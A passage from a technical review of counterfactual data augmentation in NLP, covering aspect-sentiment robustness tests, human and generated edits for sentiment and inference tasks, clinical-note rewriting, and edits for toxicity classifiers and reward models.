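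Generated training data, by contrast, probably moves the label proportions closer to those of ARTS, since most original items are positive and reversing their sentiment adds negative ones. This change alone could explain part of the gain. In *Balanced Training Data Augmentation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Liu, Tian and Song (2025) duplicate items with the rarer labels until all three labels are equally common, which gives 994 items per label for laptops. A language model then rewrites each item while keeping its aspect and label. Training on the balanced data without the rewrites would show how much balance contributes. However, they test only on the ordinary SemEval sets, so the effect on ARTS is unknown.

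### The control without the aspect

The best evidence that ARTS gains can come from the generator's habits is BERT-Sent. It never receives the aspect, so it cannot learn to link opinions to the target, yet its ARS rose as follows:

| Test | Training data | BERT | BERT-Sent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | SemEval | 50.94 | 17.40 | 33.54 |
| Laptops | SemEval and generated | 65.67 | 53.92 | 11.75 |
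| Restaurants | SemEval | 54.82 | 10.89 | 43.93 |
| Restaurants | MAMS | 62.77 | 12.95 | 49.82 |
| Restaurants | SemEval and generated | 74.82 | 45.80 | 29.02 |

On laptops, BERT-Sent gained 36.52 points, as much as any other model. Its new score of 53.92% is higher than that of every model trained only on the original data, including BERT-PT at 53.29%. The benefit of receiving the aspect shrank to under 12 points. On restaurants, MAMS training instead widened the difference between BERT, which gained eight points, and BERT-Sent, which gained two.

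Some of BERT-Sent's improvement could be legitimate, because many sentences with a reversed target have only one aspect. In another 102 laptop items and 132 restaurant items, the target shares its opinion words with a non-target aspect, as in "good food and service", so the edit reverses both opinions. These two groups together make up 70% of the laptop reversals and 47% of the restaurant reversals. A classifier can get such reversals right by noticing a "not" or recognising an unfamiliar antonym, which is useful on any text.

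Better handling of reversals cannot explain the whole gain, because BERT-Sent's ARS cannot exceed its accuracy on sentences with added aspects. Before the extra training, that accuracy was 34.64% for laptops and 30.89% for restaurants. Better handling of reversals alone could therefore have raised its laptop ARS by at most 17 points, from 17.40% to 34.64%. At least 19 points had to come from better answers on sentences with added aspects. For restaurants, at most 20 points could have come from reversals, and at least 15 had to come from added aspects.

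It is hard to see how BERT-Sent could have improved legitimately on the endings. For the sentence "The food is great, but the service is severely slow", "positive" and "negative" are equally defensible answers if a reader doesn't know which aspect the question is about. In the generated data, however, the question is always about the original part of the sentence, not the attached part. BERT-Sent must have learned to recognise the attached part, or to infer the answer from it.

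The burger sentence shows how far such a rule can go. Suppose that a classifier judges only the opening words and ignores the rest:

| Version | Answer from the opening | Correct for burgers | Correct for fries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasty burgers, and crispy fries | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Terrible burgers, but crispy fries | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Tasty burgers, but soggy fries | Positive | Positive | Negative |
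| Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | Positive | Positive | Positive |

The rule gets the whole group right for the burgers but not for the fries. A classifier that isn't given the aspect can't get both groups right, because the two middle sentences require opposite answers for the two targets. This conflict arises only where the program can reverse non-target opinions. In most other groups, a classifier can get every version right by judging the original part of the sentence as a whole. The program can reverse non-target opinions in a smaller share of the laptop items than of the restaurant items, which probably helps explain why BERT-Sent scored higher on laptops.

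None of this proves that ordinary BERT learned the same patterns. It receives the aspect, so it could have improved by making better use of it. The ARS doesn't show which pattern a classifier used. One way to find out would be to test the trained model on an attached aspect, such as the slow service, instead of the original target, but Xing and colleagues do not report such a test. A model that had learned to connect opinions with aspects would predict "negative", while one that had learned to ignore endings would probably predict "positive".

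### When the training edits cover only part of the test

If the gains came from a general ability to find the right opinion, training on one kind of edit should help with the others. Liu and colleagues found little sign of this with ordinary data augmentation. Adding only sentences with extra aspects gave BERT about a third of the restaurant gain that Xing and colleagues got from all three edits. The base version of RoBERTa rose only from 56.30% to 57.26%, and lost half a point on the ordinary test. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the match between training and test data, and argue that simply adding generated sentences has very limited effect when they don't resemble the test.

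Training on reversed targets alone produced a clearer mismatch. These are the laptop results for RoBERTa-large, in percent:

| Test | Original data | With reversed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | 82.63 | 81.35 |
| Target reversed | 61.46 | 74.16 |
| Non-targets reversed | 83.70 | 55.11 |
| Aspects added | 80.47 | 66.55 |

The model gained 13 points on the edit it was trained on and lost 29 and 14 points on the other two edits. Total ARTS accuracy fell from 77.32% to 76.66%. The loss on reversed non-targets was almost twice as large as the loss on restaurants.

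The divergence term reduces the problem. On laptops, as on restaurants, the model trained with this term on added aspects also improved on the edits it had not been trained on, by three points on reversed targets and two on reversed non-targets. These gains are small, but they are better evidence of a general improvement than its four-point gain on added aspects.

### The same experiment on later SemEval data

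Agha, Frasincar and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Aspect Robustness Score of the HAABSA++ Model Using Adversarial Training*, repeated the experiment on restaurant reviews from SemEval 2015 and 2016. HAABSA++ first consults a hand-built knowledge base about restaurants, and uses a neural network when that gives no clear answer. The researchers applied the three ARTS edits to both the training and test sentences. These are the results, in percent, for the neural network on its own:

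| Measure | 2015, original data | 2015, with generated data | 2016, original data | 2016, with generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original items | 77.1 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Accuracy on original and edited items | 62.0 | 76.9 | 67.3 | 84.9 |
| ARS | 24.2 | 57.6 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

The ARS gains of 33 and 40 points are as large as the biggest in the original study. On the SemEval 2014 restaurant data, the network's ARS rose from 31.5% to 66.2%. The effect is therefore easy to reproduce, but the confound is still present because the training and test edits again follow the same rules.

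After the extra training, the 2016 network's accuracy was 83.3% on the original sentences and about 85.7% on the edited ones, calculated by removing the originals from the pooled figure. The higher accuracy on edited sentences is odd, because an edited sentence usually contains the difficulties of the original plus a new one. The endings may explain it, since they rule out at least one label. Another likely reason is that the program can reverse only opinions with explicit opinion words, and such items tend to be easier.

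The extra training also lowered accuracy on the original test items. The 2016 loss was 3.4 points, or about 21 of 623 items. The 2015 loss of half a point was only three of 559 items and could easily be chance. The full HAABSA++ system lost about 1.5 points in both years. Agha and colleagues suggest that the generated sentences made the training data less like the ordinary test. In the 2016 training set, only 1,769 of the 5,640 sentences were originals.

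Ordinary accuracy does not always fall. Fei and colleagues' synthetic data raised it for every model, although by less than one point on average for restaurants. Xing and colleagues do not report accuracy on ordinary items after the extra training, so it is unknown whether their much larger ARTS gains came with a drop in ordinary accuracy.

### Matching numbers in two papers

Some of Fei and colleagues' results for individual edits coincide with numbers that Xing and colleagues had published earlier for a different comparison. Fei and colleagues list accuracy on edited restaurant sentences before and after adding synthetic training data. Xing and colleagues list accuracy on unedited and edited sentences, with no synthetic data in training. In these seven cases, the "after" score in the first paper equals the "unedited" score in the second:

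| Model and edit | Fei and colleagues, before → after | Xing and colleagues, unedited → edited |
|---|---|---|
| MemNet, target reversed | 27.54 → 80.73 | 80.73 → 27.54 |
| MemNet, non-targets reversed | 73.65 → 84.46 | 84.46 → 73.65 |
| MemNet, aspects added | 60.71 → 75.18 | 75.18 → 60.71 |
| AttLSTM, target reversed | 28.98 → 82.98 | 82.98 → 28.96 |
| AttLSTM, aspects added | 52.32 → 75.98 | 75.98 → 52.32 |
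| GCN, target reversed | 34.78 → 86.76 | 86.76 → 35.58 |
| GCN, non-targets reversed | 79.50 → 88.51 | 88.51 → 79.50 |

All three MemNet gains (53.19, 10.81 and 14.47 points) therefore equal the three drops in the earlier paper. Fei and colleagues could have obtained matching "before" scores by reusing published results or reproducing them exactly with the same code. The matching "after" scores are harder to explain, because they should come from newly trained models. One match could be chance, but seven matches among the 12 scores that have a counterpart for a non-BERT model almost certainly are not. This pattern would arise if scores for unedited sentences had ended up in the column for synthetic data. Fei and colleagues don't explain the matches, which may have another cause.

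The practical consequences are limited, because none of the "after" scores for the BERT models match in this way. Excluding MemNet, AttLSTM and GCN also barely changes the non-BERT models' average gain on reversed targets, which is 51.87 points for the remaining five models and 52.31 points in the paper for all eight.

But the separate scores are also hard to reconcile with the totals. With synthetic data, AttLSTM scores between 75.98% and 82.98% on the original items and each type of edit, but only 33.38% on ARTS restaurants overall. Plain accuracy cannot be lower overall than it is on every part. A score such as ARS, which counts a group as correct only if every item in it is correct, can be, but it would be this low only if two errors hardly ever fell in the same group. The separate scores imply 770 errors, and the 33.38% total implies that about 746 of the 1,120 groups contain at least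 one. Errors on near copies of a sentence normally fall in the same group far more often than that.

Whether synthetic data or MAMS is better for training also depends on the measure. In Fei and colleagues' results, BERT scores 79.38% on ARTS restaurants when trained on MAMS and 75.35% when trained on SemEval plus synthetic data, whereas Xing and colleagues found the opposite ranking. This would fit the confound, since Fei and colleagues' synthetic sentences resemble ARTS less closely than Xing and colleagues' do. But the two figures may use different measures. MemNet's score more than doubles with MAMS training, from 33.34% to 69.67%, whereas Xing and colleagues found a rise in ARS of only 2.5 points. If the MAMS figures are plain accuracy, the comparable figure for BERT with synthetic data is about 85%, and the ranking is the same in both papers.

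Xing and colleagues' paper has a smaller inconsistency. Its abstract gives the largest gain from generated data as 32.85 points and its introduction gives it as 35.37, but the results table contains a gain of 36.79 points.

### How much of the gap on MAMS closes

MAMS contains no program-made edits, so Fei and colleagues' gains there are more informative than their gains on ARTS. They can be compared with what the same models achieve when they train on MAMS itself:

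| Model | SemEval data | With synthetic data | Trained on MAMS | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.32 | 56.85 | 82.52 | 18% |
| BERT-PT | 54.16 | 58.69 | 83.10 | 16% |
| Fei and colleagues' model with BERT | 57.03 | 62.37 | 84.23 | 20% |
| The same, with contrastive losses and discriminator | 57.03 | 63.58 | 84.23 | 24% |

In the last row, the model starts 27.20 points below its MAMS-trained version. Using all the methods together adds 6.55 points, which closes about 24% of that gap.

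Part of the remaining gap may have little to do with robustness. The MAMS training set has 11,186 human-labelled items, about three times as many as the SemEval restaurant set. The label proportions also differ, with neutral items making up 45% of the MAMS test set but only 18% of the SemEval training data. A model that never answered "neutral" could score at most 55% on the MAMS test. Always answering "neutral" would score 45%, which is more than the 39.27% average of the ten models without BERT after SemEval training.

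Label proportions could also explain some of the gain. Fei and colleagues' program changes some positive and negative opinions to neutral, so a classifier trained on its output may predict "neutral" more often. Accuracy for each label would show how much this matters, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

However, the synthetic sentences that helped most on MAMS were the ones with added aspects. These keep the labels of the original sentences, so a shift towards "neutral" is unlikely to explain their effect. Synthetic data also helped models whose training data already had many mixed sentences. Adding it to the MAMS training set raised Fei and colleagues' BERT model from 84.23% to 86.04% on the MAMS test.

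## Whether counterfactual training carries over to new domains

Synthetic training data also helps on MAMS, but the MAMS sentences come from the same pool of restaurant reviews as the training data. Researchers have mostly tested counterfactual examples in new domains using two other tasks, film-review sentiment and natural language inference. The examples have done well on film-review sentiment but poorly on natural language inference.

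### How people revised the texts

Kaushik and colleagues recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two workers and asked them to reverse its sentiment. Besides swapping adjectives, the workers turned facts into disappointed hopes ("is fantastic" became "is supposed to be fantastic"), put praise in ironic quotation marks, and raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2% and kept one per review. Of the word positions that either worker edited, both edited only 25.5% on average, and a smaller share in long reviews.

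For natural language inference, the workers changed only one sentence in each pair. For example, "Students are indoors" follows from a sentence about students in a lecture hall, and a worker turned the pair into a contradiction by changing the lecture hall to a soccer field. The workers made 6,664 edited pairs from about 1,700 original training pairs, for a total of about 8,300.

The effect of the edits is clearest in the simplest models, such as a support vector machine (SVM) that adds up a learned weight for each word. Like the recurrent network, the SVM did poorly on whichever version of the reviews it wasn't trained on. Training on originals gave 80.0% on original reviews and 51.0% on revised ones, and training on revisions gave 58.3% and 91.2%. From the originals, the SVM had learned to treat "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. Revised horror reviews keep the word "horror"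 but reverse the sentiment, so the word no longer predicts sentiment when the training data includes both versions. Training on both gave 83.7% and 87.3%.

Kaushik and colleagues then tested the models on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. They compared 1,700 originals plus their revisions with 3,400 originals, so both training sets were the same size. The set with revisions did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, the test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative items. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, balanced the labels and ran a similar comparison. These are the gains from revisions, in points, for BERT and for Naive Bayes, another simple model based on word counts:

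| Test set | Naive Bayes, unbalanced | Naive Bayes, balanced | BERT, unbalanced | BERT, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 15.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Tweets | 9.3 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 12.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

In the balanced comparison, the largest gains shrank to about a third of their size, so label proportions probably explain much of them. But the revisions still helped all four models on all three test sets, which is good evidence that the benefit carries over to new domains for sentiment.

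### Why editing the right words helps

The 2020 study also offers a simple model of the mechanism. Let x₁ be the feature that decides the label, such as the opinion in a review, and x₂ a spurious feature, such as the genre. A hidden common cause z affects both:

x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃

Suppose that z and the three u terms are independent and have variance 1. Linear regression then gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0, so it ignores the genre. But if x₁ is visible only with a measurement error of variance v, the weights become

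w₁ = 3 / (3 + 2v), w₂ = v / (3 + 2v)

With v = 1, the coefficients on the opinion (x₁) and the genre (x₂) are 0.6 and 0.2. The regression now uses the genre to compensate for error in the measurement of the opinion. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text has a similar effect to measurement error. Counterfactual editing avoids this by setting x₁ independently of z, so that x₂ no longer predicts the label.

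Blurring the spurious feature should help too. If x₂ also has a measurement error, with variance 3, the weights move to 0.64 and 0.07. This leads to a prediction about text. Replacing the edited words in the training data with random words should hurt most in new domains, while replacing the unedited words should hurt less there or even help. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, after replacing all words of one kind in the film reviews:

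| Model and test | Edited words replaced | Unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, film reviews | −11 | −10 |
| SVM, Yelp reviews | −28.7 | +1.5 |
| BERT, film reviews | −18.4 | −16.1 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | −31.4 | −13.6 |

The SVM results fit the prediction well, but the BERT results fit only the weaker version, since BERT lost accuracy on Yelp either way. The edited words make up a minority of each review, so their larger effect on Yelp is more convincing. The pattern did not appear when an attention mechanism or a gradient method chose the words instead of people.

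A similar test on inference is harder to interpret. BERT's accuracy on one new dataset fell from 75.6% to 53.3%, close to chance for two labels, when random words replaced the ones people had highlighted as important. It fell to 70.8% when random words replaced the rest. But many of the selected pairs had far more highlighted words than other words, so replacing the highlighted words also destroyed more text.

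Kaushik and colleagues also tried four automatic systems, published between 2017 and 2020, that rewrite a review to have the opposite sentiment. Training on these rewrites beat training on the same amount of original data in only 8 of the 48 comparisons in their table, although they write that it "often" did. Training on human revisions did better than the original data in all 12 comparisons. The automatic systems were much weaker than current language models, and Balashankar and colleagues later got good results on six other sentiment datasets with generated edits and a better labeller.

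### The contrary result on inference

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether the inference edits help on text from other sources. They trained RoBERTa on three sets: the 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary pairs from the same source (SNLI), and the 1,700 originals alone. They drew five samples of the ordinary pairs and ran each round of training 20 times with different settings. They tested the models on MNLI, which has the same task but uses text from ten other sources.

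The augmented set did better than the 1,700 originals but no better than an equally large set of 8,300 ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the augmented set is less varied than the ordinary one. It contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the originals. An edited copy repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a new example does.

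The edits also hurt performance on one test, which appends "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair. This adds two negative words but leaves the correct label unchanged. The model trained on the augmented set did worse on it than either of the other models, including the one trained on a fifth as much data. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing link between negation and the label "contradiction".

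These results are compatible with the gains that Kaushik and colleagues measured on edited pairs. In training sets of 8,300 pairs, including edits raised BERT's accuracy on pairs with a revised first sentence from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered it on ordinary SNLI pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. Training on edits thus helped on other edited text, hurt slightly on ordinary text from the same source, and made no difference on text from new sources.

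### A small example with two valid clues

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) suggests that a model can learn to ignore robust features that editors leave unchanged. Robust features are those whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza. The statement "two children are eating" is true, and an editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". Both words are robust features. If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same in the original and edited statements while the label changes, so a model learns that numbers don't matter.

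Their linear model makes this exact. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each clue equal its strength times y, plus random noise with variance 1. As an example, give the verb a strength of 0.6, the number 0.8 and a spurious clue 1.0. Least-squares training on the original data gives each clue the weight

weight = strength / (1 + sum of the squared strengths)

The sum is 0.36 + 0.64 + 1 = 2, so the weights are 0.20, 0.27 and 0.33. The spurious clue gets the largest weight because it is the strongest in the training data.

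Suppose editors now add a copy of every example with the verb and the label reversed. In the copies, the number still points to the old label, so its average relation to the label is +0.8 in one half of the data and −0.8 in the other. These cancel out, so the number gets a weight of zero, as does the spurious clue for the same reason. Only the verb has a nonzero weight, 0.6 / 1.36 = 0.44. If the editors had reversed the number along with the verb, only the spurious clue would have gotten a weight of zero.

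The weights determine how accurate the model is when the spurious clue behaves as it did in training, has no relation to the label, or points the wrong way:

| Training data | Verb | Number | Spurious clue | Clue as in training | Clue unrelated | Clue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| With the verb edited | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
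| With both edited | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Editing only the verb protects the model against a reversed clue, but when the clue is unrelated, the model does worse than one trained without edits. If the verb had a strength of 0.8 and the number a strength of 0.6, the model trained on edited verbs would score 78.8%, higher than the model trained without edits. The benefit therefore depends on how much of the valid evidence the edits cover.

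Joshi and He consider data where the spurious clue is unrelated to the label. They calculate that training on edits that change only some of the valid features gives worse results there than training without edits, if the edited features supply less than about 77% of the valid features' total squared strength. Their derivation treats the edited and unedited valid features as uncorrelated, although both follow the label. Including that correlation lowers the threshold to 50%, so incomplete edits can still do harm, but over a narrower range.

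### What happens with real edits

To test the idea on text, Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 originals and their 700 edited copies. The baseline trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over five samples of the data:

| Edits in the test | Ordinary pairs | Trained on replaced words | Trained on inserted words | Trained on replaced phrases |
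|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 75.06 | 81.81 | 71.08 | 77.23 |
| Inserted words | 71.38 | 74.04 | 78.98 | 76.59 |
| Replaced phrases | 73.84 | 74.93 | 71.74 | 75.40 |
| Changed numbers | 69.12 | 72.42 | 68.15 | 70.77 |
| Negation | 66.75 | 68.75 | 57.75 | 67.25 |
| Deleted words | 63.60 | 67.04 | 68.80 | 70.40 |

Training on inserted words helped with insertions and deletions but hurt on every other type of change, as the linear example predicts. The loss on negation was nine points. Training on replaced words or phrases helped on every type.

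This result is milder than the one in the main part of the paper, which used a single sample of the data. In that sample, the model trained on replaced words did worse than the baseline on all five types it had not seen. Choosing different originals was enough to reverse the conclusion. The harm also mostly disappeared with a larger training set of 7,000 pairs, only 10% of which were edits. Overall accuracy on edited pairs then rose from 71.41% to about 73% with each of the three types.

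Joshi and He's experiments on MNLI are consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues. With the training set fixed at 1,400 pairs, accuracy rose as the number of edit types grew. As the training set grew, edited examples lost their advantage at about 2,000 pairs, after which ordinary examples did better. Better pretraining also reduced the value of the edits. BERT scored 60.2% with augmented data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with augmented data and 73.8% with ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from the few relevant examples in ordinary data.

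This helps explain the contrast with film reviews. Words such as "excellent" and "awful" keep much the same meaning in reviews of films, phones and restaurants, so editors who change them cover much of the evidence that matters in other domains. In natural language inference, almost any word can decide the label, so editors who habitually make the same few kinds of change cover only a small part of the evidence.

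More varied edits may therefore help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model make larger changes than a minimal edit allows. For sentiment classification, training on these edits beat training on human revisions in some settings, including on other domains. The number of edits also matters. *CREST* (2023), a study of generated counterfactuals, reports that adding valid edits equal to 4% of a film-review training set improved accuracy on every outside dataset, by more than human revisions did. When the share grew to 85%, accuracy on those datasets began to fall.

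### When rewriting should help

In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) rewrite the spurious feature while keeping the label. Their main case is a classifier that identifies medical conditions from clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so the classifier can learn to recognise a caregiver's writing style instead of the condition. It then fails at a hospital that assigns patients differently.

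The ideal training set would contain every note as each caregiver would have written it, always with the same diagnosis. Style would then predict nothing. Feder and colleagues show that the best classifier for such data also has the best worst-case accuracy across all the settings their model allows. The argument needs several assumptions:

- The spurious feature is known, and the training data record it for every note.
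- Only the link between caregivers and conditions changes. The conditions stay equally common, and each caregiver's style stays the same.
- Every note contains the relevant medical information in a form that can be separated from the style.
- Other records, such as medications and laboratory results, account for any link between the choice of caregiver and the content of the notes.

Generating believable notes requires the last assumption. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always mentions it. A language model that imitates this caregiver may add high blood pressure to a healthy patient's note, which would make the label wrong. Matching patients by their medical records reduces this risk.

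For the clinical notes, Feder and colleagues work with vectors. They take the vector of a note written earlier in the patient's stay and find a similar patient whose final note came from the other caregiver. They then add the change between that second patient's earlier and final notes:

estimated note = own earlier note + (similar patient's final note − similar patient's earlier note)

This is the difference-in-differences method from economics and medicine. It assumes that a caregiver changes the notes of similar patients in the same way.

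### Rewriting or reweighting

A simpler remedy, which needs no generated text, is to give more weight to rare combinations of caregiver and condition, but this wastes data. Suppose two conditions are equally common, two caregivers are equally busy, and 90% of 1,000 notes follow the usual pairing. Giving each of the 900 usual notes a weight of 0.56 and each of the 100 unusual ones a weight of 5 removes the correlation. By the standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw², this reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 360. If 99% of the notes follow the usual pairing, removing the correlation reduces it to about 40.

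Rewriting avoids this loss because every note supplies an example for every caregiver. For N original notes, Feder and colleagues bound the error on data without the correlation, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

training error + √(log(1/δ) / N) + d + λ

Here d is the average distance between the generated notes and those the caregivers would have written, and λ is a further penalty that disappears as the generated notes become accurate. More data reduces the second term but doesn't correct bad rewriting. In simulations, reweighting was the better choice only when the rewrites were quite inaccurate.

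The results on outside data are encouraging. Feder and colleagues trained a medical version of BERT on notes from MIMIC-III, a large hospital records database, and tested it on notes from another hospital. Their counterfactual rewrites raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs, and outperformed reweighting and three other methods. Notes that a language model generated without any matching gave the best results on the original data but helped less at the new hospital than every other method. The new hospital's caregivers are different people with their own writing styles, so this test goes beyond what the assumptions cover.

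A second experiment used restaurant reviews and created a correlation between the rating and whether the review discussed the food. When this correlation changed, a plain classifier's accuracy was 64%. Reweighting raised it to 68% and matched rewrites to 75%, while unmatched generation lowered it to 62%. On data without the artificial correlation, none of the remedies beat the plain classifier's 85%. The gain depends on the spurious correlation changing. Kaushik and colleagues make the same point by noting that a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews may fail for kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks.

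### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

There is little evidence on whether counterfactual data still helps large language models in new domains. *COFFEQA* (2026), a study of question answering, notes that fine-tuning such models on counterfactual data "has received limited attention". Most recent studies use an easier test, either the original test set or a set of edited examples.

*Macro* (2026) reports results of the first kind for two multilingual topic-classification datasets. Fine-tuning on the original data already gave most of the improvement over the untrained model, so counterfactuals could add little. Counterfactuals from one baseline generator lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%, and only the study's own method helped on both datasets. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) uses human-made counterfactuals as its out-of-distribution data and finds that training on generated ones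 generally improves topic classification across languages. These test examples, like those in ARTS, resemble the training edits more closely than text from a new domain would. Wang and colleagues also rely on these two kinds of test.

The coverage problem remains relevant because some researchers still ask for minimal edits, and language models, like people, can repeatedly make the same kinds of edits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) instructs a language model to change as little as possible in the first sentence and nothing in the second.

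Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) ran a stricter test of synthetic data, using course reviews. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, they had GPT-5-nano write 10,000 reviews from scratch, each with one to three specified aspects and sentiments. They trained BERT on these reviews and tested it on two sets of real student feedback labelled by humans. The scores below are micro-F1 for identifying which aspects a review mentions. Micro-F1 combines the share of predicted aspects that are correct with the share of labelled aspects that the model finds.

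| Training data | Herath feedback, nine aspects | EduRABSA feedback, seven aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic reviews only | 0.402 | 0.448 |
| Real reviews only | 0.767 | 0.751 |
| Synthetic, then real | 0.784 | 0.753 |

Training on synthetic reviews alone gave 52% and 60% of the score from training on real reviews. On the Herath data, about 2,000 real reviews were far more useful than 10,000 synthetic ones. Training on synthetic reviews first and then on real ones was slightly better than training on real reviews alone, but the difference is within the uncertainty of the results.

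Wrong labels are part of the problem. When GPT-5.2 checked 250 of the synthetic reviews under strict instructions, it found the intended sentiment for only 42% of the labelled aspects. Aperstein and Apartsin then used a cheaper model to score every review. Training on the better-scoring half gave a sentiment error of 0.356 on the Herath data, against 0.411 for a random half. A more careful comparison used 3,441 pairs of reviews matched for aspects, sentiments, length and formality but differing in how well the text supported the labels. Training on the better-supported reviews gave a lower sentiment error (0.412 against 0.519) and raised the aspect score from 0.338 to 0.400, which still leaves most of the gap to 0.767.

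These reviews are new texts, not edited copies, so the study does not test counterfactual pairs. But it shows how much performance a model can lose when all of its training data is synthetic, even on a task as familiar as classifying reviews.

### What a fair transfer test needs

Adding counterfactual edits also makes the training set larger, so the comparison should be with a set of the same size that contains only ordinary examples. Without that control, Huang and colleagues would have found a benefit from edits. *CORE* (2022) includes such a baseline in its evaluation of the generator.

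A fair test on film reviews would compare 1,700 revisions with a much larger number of ordinary reviews, because revisions are more expensive. In the pilot studies of Kaushik and colleagues, workers needed about five minutes to revise a review, and each revision cost $0.65. Ordinary film reviews come with star ratings, so their labels are almost free. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT reached 93.2% accuracy on original reviews when trained on 19,000 originals, compared with 88.5% when trained on 3,400 originals and revisions. However, they did not include the model trained on 19,000 originals in their comparison on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. For natural language inference, Huang and colleagues cite evidence that writing a new example takes about as long as editing one, so datasets of equal size take roughly equal time to produce. With generated edits, checking the labels may be the main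 expense.

BERT's accuracy gain from training on revised film reviews ranged from 2.3 points on Yelp to 10.2 on tweets, so testing on one new dataset can be misleading. Researchers should test on several unseen domains, using datasets from other sources rather than further edits of the training source, and should balance the labels or report accuracy for each label.

Evaluations need several training runs and several data samples. On the Herath data, the score of the model trained on synthetic reviews had a standard deviation of 0.07 across five runs, which is larger than the gain from many methods. Repeating the training on the same data is not enough, because Joshi and He's results changed direction when they drew new samples.

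Huang and colleagues come closest to meeting all four requirements, but they used only one new dataset for the main comparison and a model from 2019. A similar test with current language models, varied edits and checked labels would show whether their negative result still holds.

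## Toxicity classifiers and reward models

Websites use text classifiers to filter abusive comments. AI developers use a related kind of program, called a reward model, to give numerical scores to a language model's answers to questions or requests. They train the reward model on pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled, then use its scores to pick answers or to train the language model further.

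Both classes of edit apply to these programs:

| Edit | Comment filter | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Label-changing | Remove the insult that makes a comment abusive | Insert a factual error, so that "Apollo 11 landed in 1969" becomes "Apollo 11 landed in 1959" and deserves a lower score |
| Label-preserving | Change which religion a harmless comment mentions | Put the date in bold, which should not affect the score |

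For a reward model, the label is which of two answers is better. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the widely used Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that y₁ is better than y₂ as

p(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A 2-point lead in reward corresponds to an 88% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Training minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the preferred answer winning. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the preferred answers were longer, a model could reach 80% accuracy just by comparing lengths. A classifier that uses only overall tone reaches about the same accuracy on the SemEval reviews.

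### Human and generated edits for harmful language

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher et al., 2023) compared human edits with those of Polyjuice, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Flan-T5, an openly available language model. The human edits came from earlier studies, in which crowdworkers had made sexist texts non-sexist and experts had turned hate speech into harmless text and vice versa. Sen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on originals mixed with edits from each source, keeping all training sets the same size so that no method benefited from extra data. They then tested the classifiers on seven datasets from other sources and on HateCheck, a collection of difficult cases.

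On hate speech, training on human edits gave the best average result on outside data, and ChatGPT's edits came second among the single sources. On sexism, a mixture of human and generated edits did best. Classifiers trained on edits from Polyjuice or Flan-T5 did poorly on outside data. However, human edits lowered scores on test items from the same source as the training data.

Wrong labels probably explain much of the difference between generators. Sen and colleagues gave every generated edit the opposite label to its original without checking it. Two of them later labelled 100 edits per generator for each task and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate-speech edits should have kept the original label. The rates for ChatGPT were 14% for sexism and 42% for hate speech, which implies combined rates of about 79% and 84% for Polyjuice and Flan-T5. The comparison disadvantages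 Polyjuice because its edits are not meant to flip any particular label. Polyjuice edits had helped Balashankar and colleagues on film reviews, but they used a separate labeller.

Flan-T5, for example, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", and this went into the training data as non-sexist. When asked to turn harmless text into hate speech, ChatGPT sometimes refused. Sen and colleagues tried to filter out these refusals, but some remained in the data with the label "hate". Four of the five hate-speech edits that were hardest for the classifier to learn were polite refusals.

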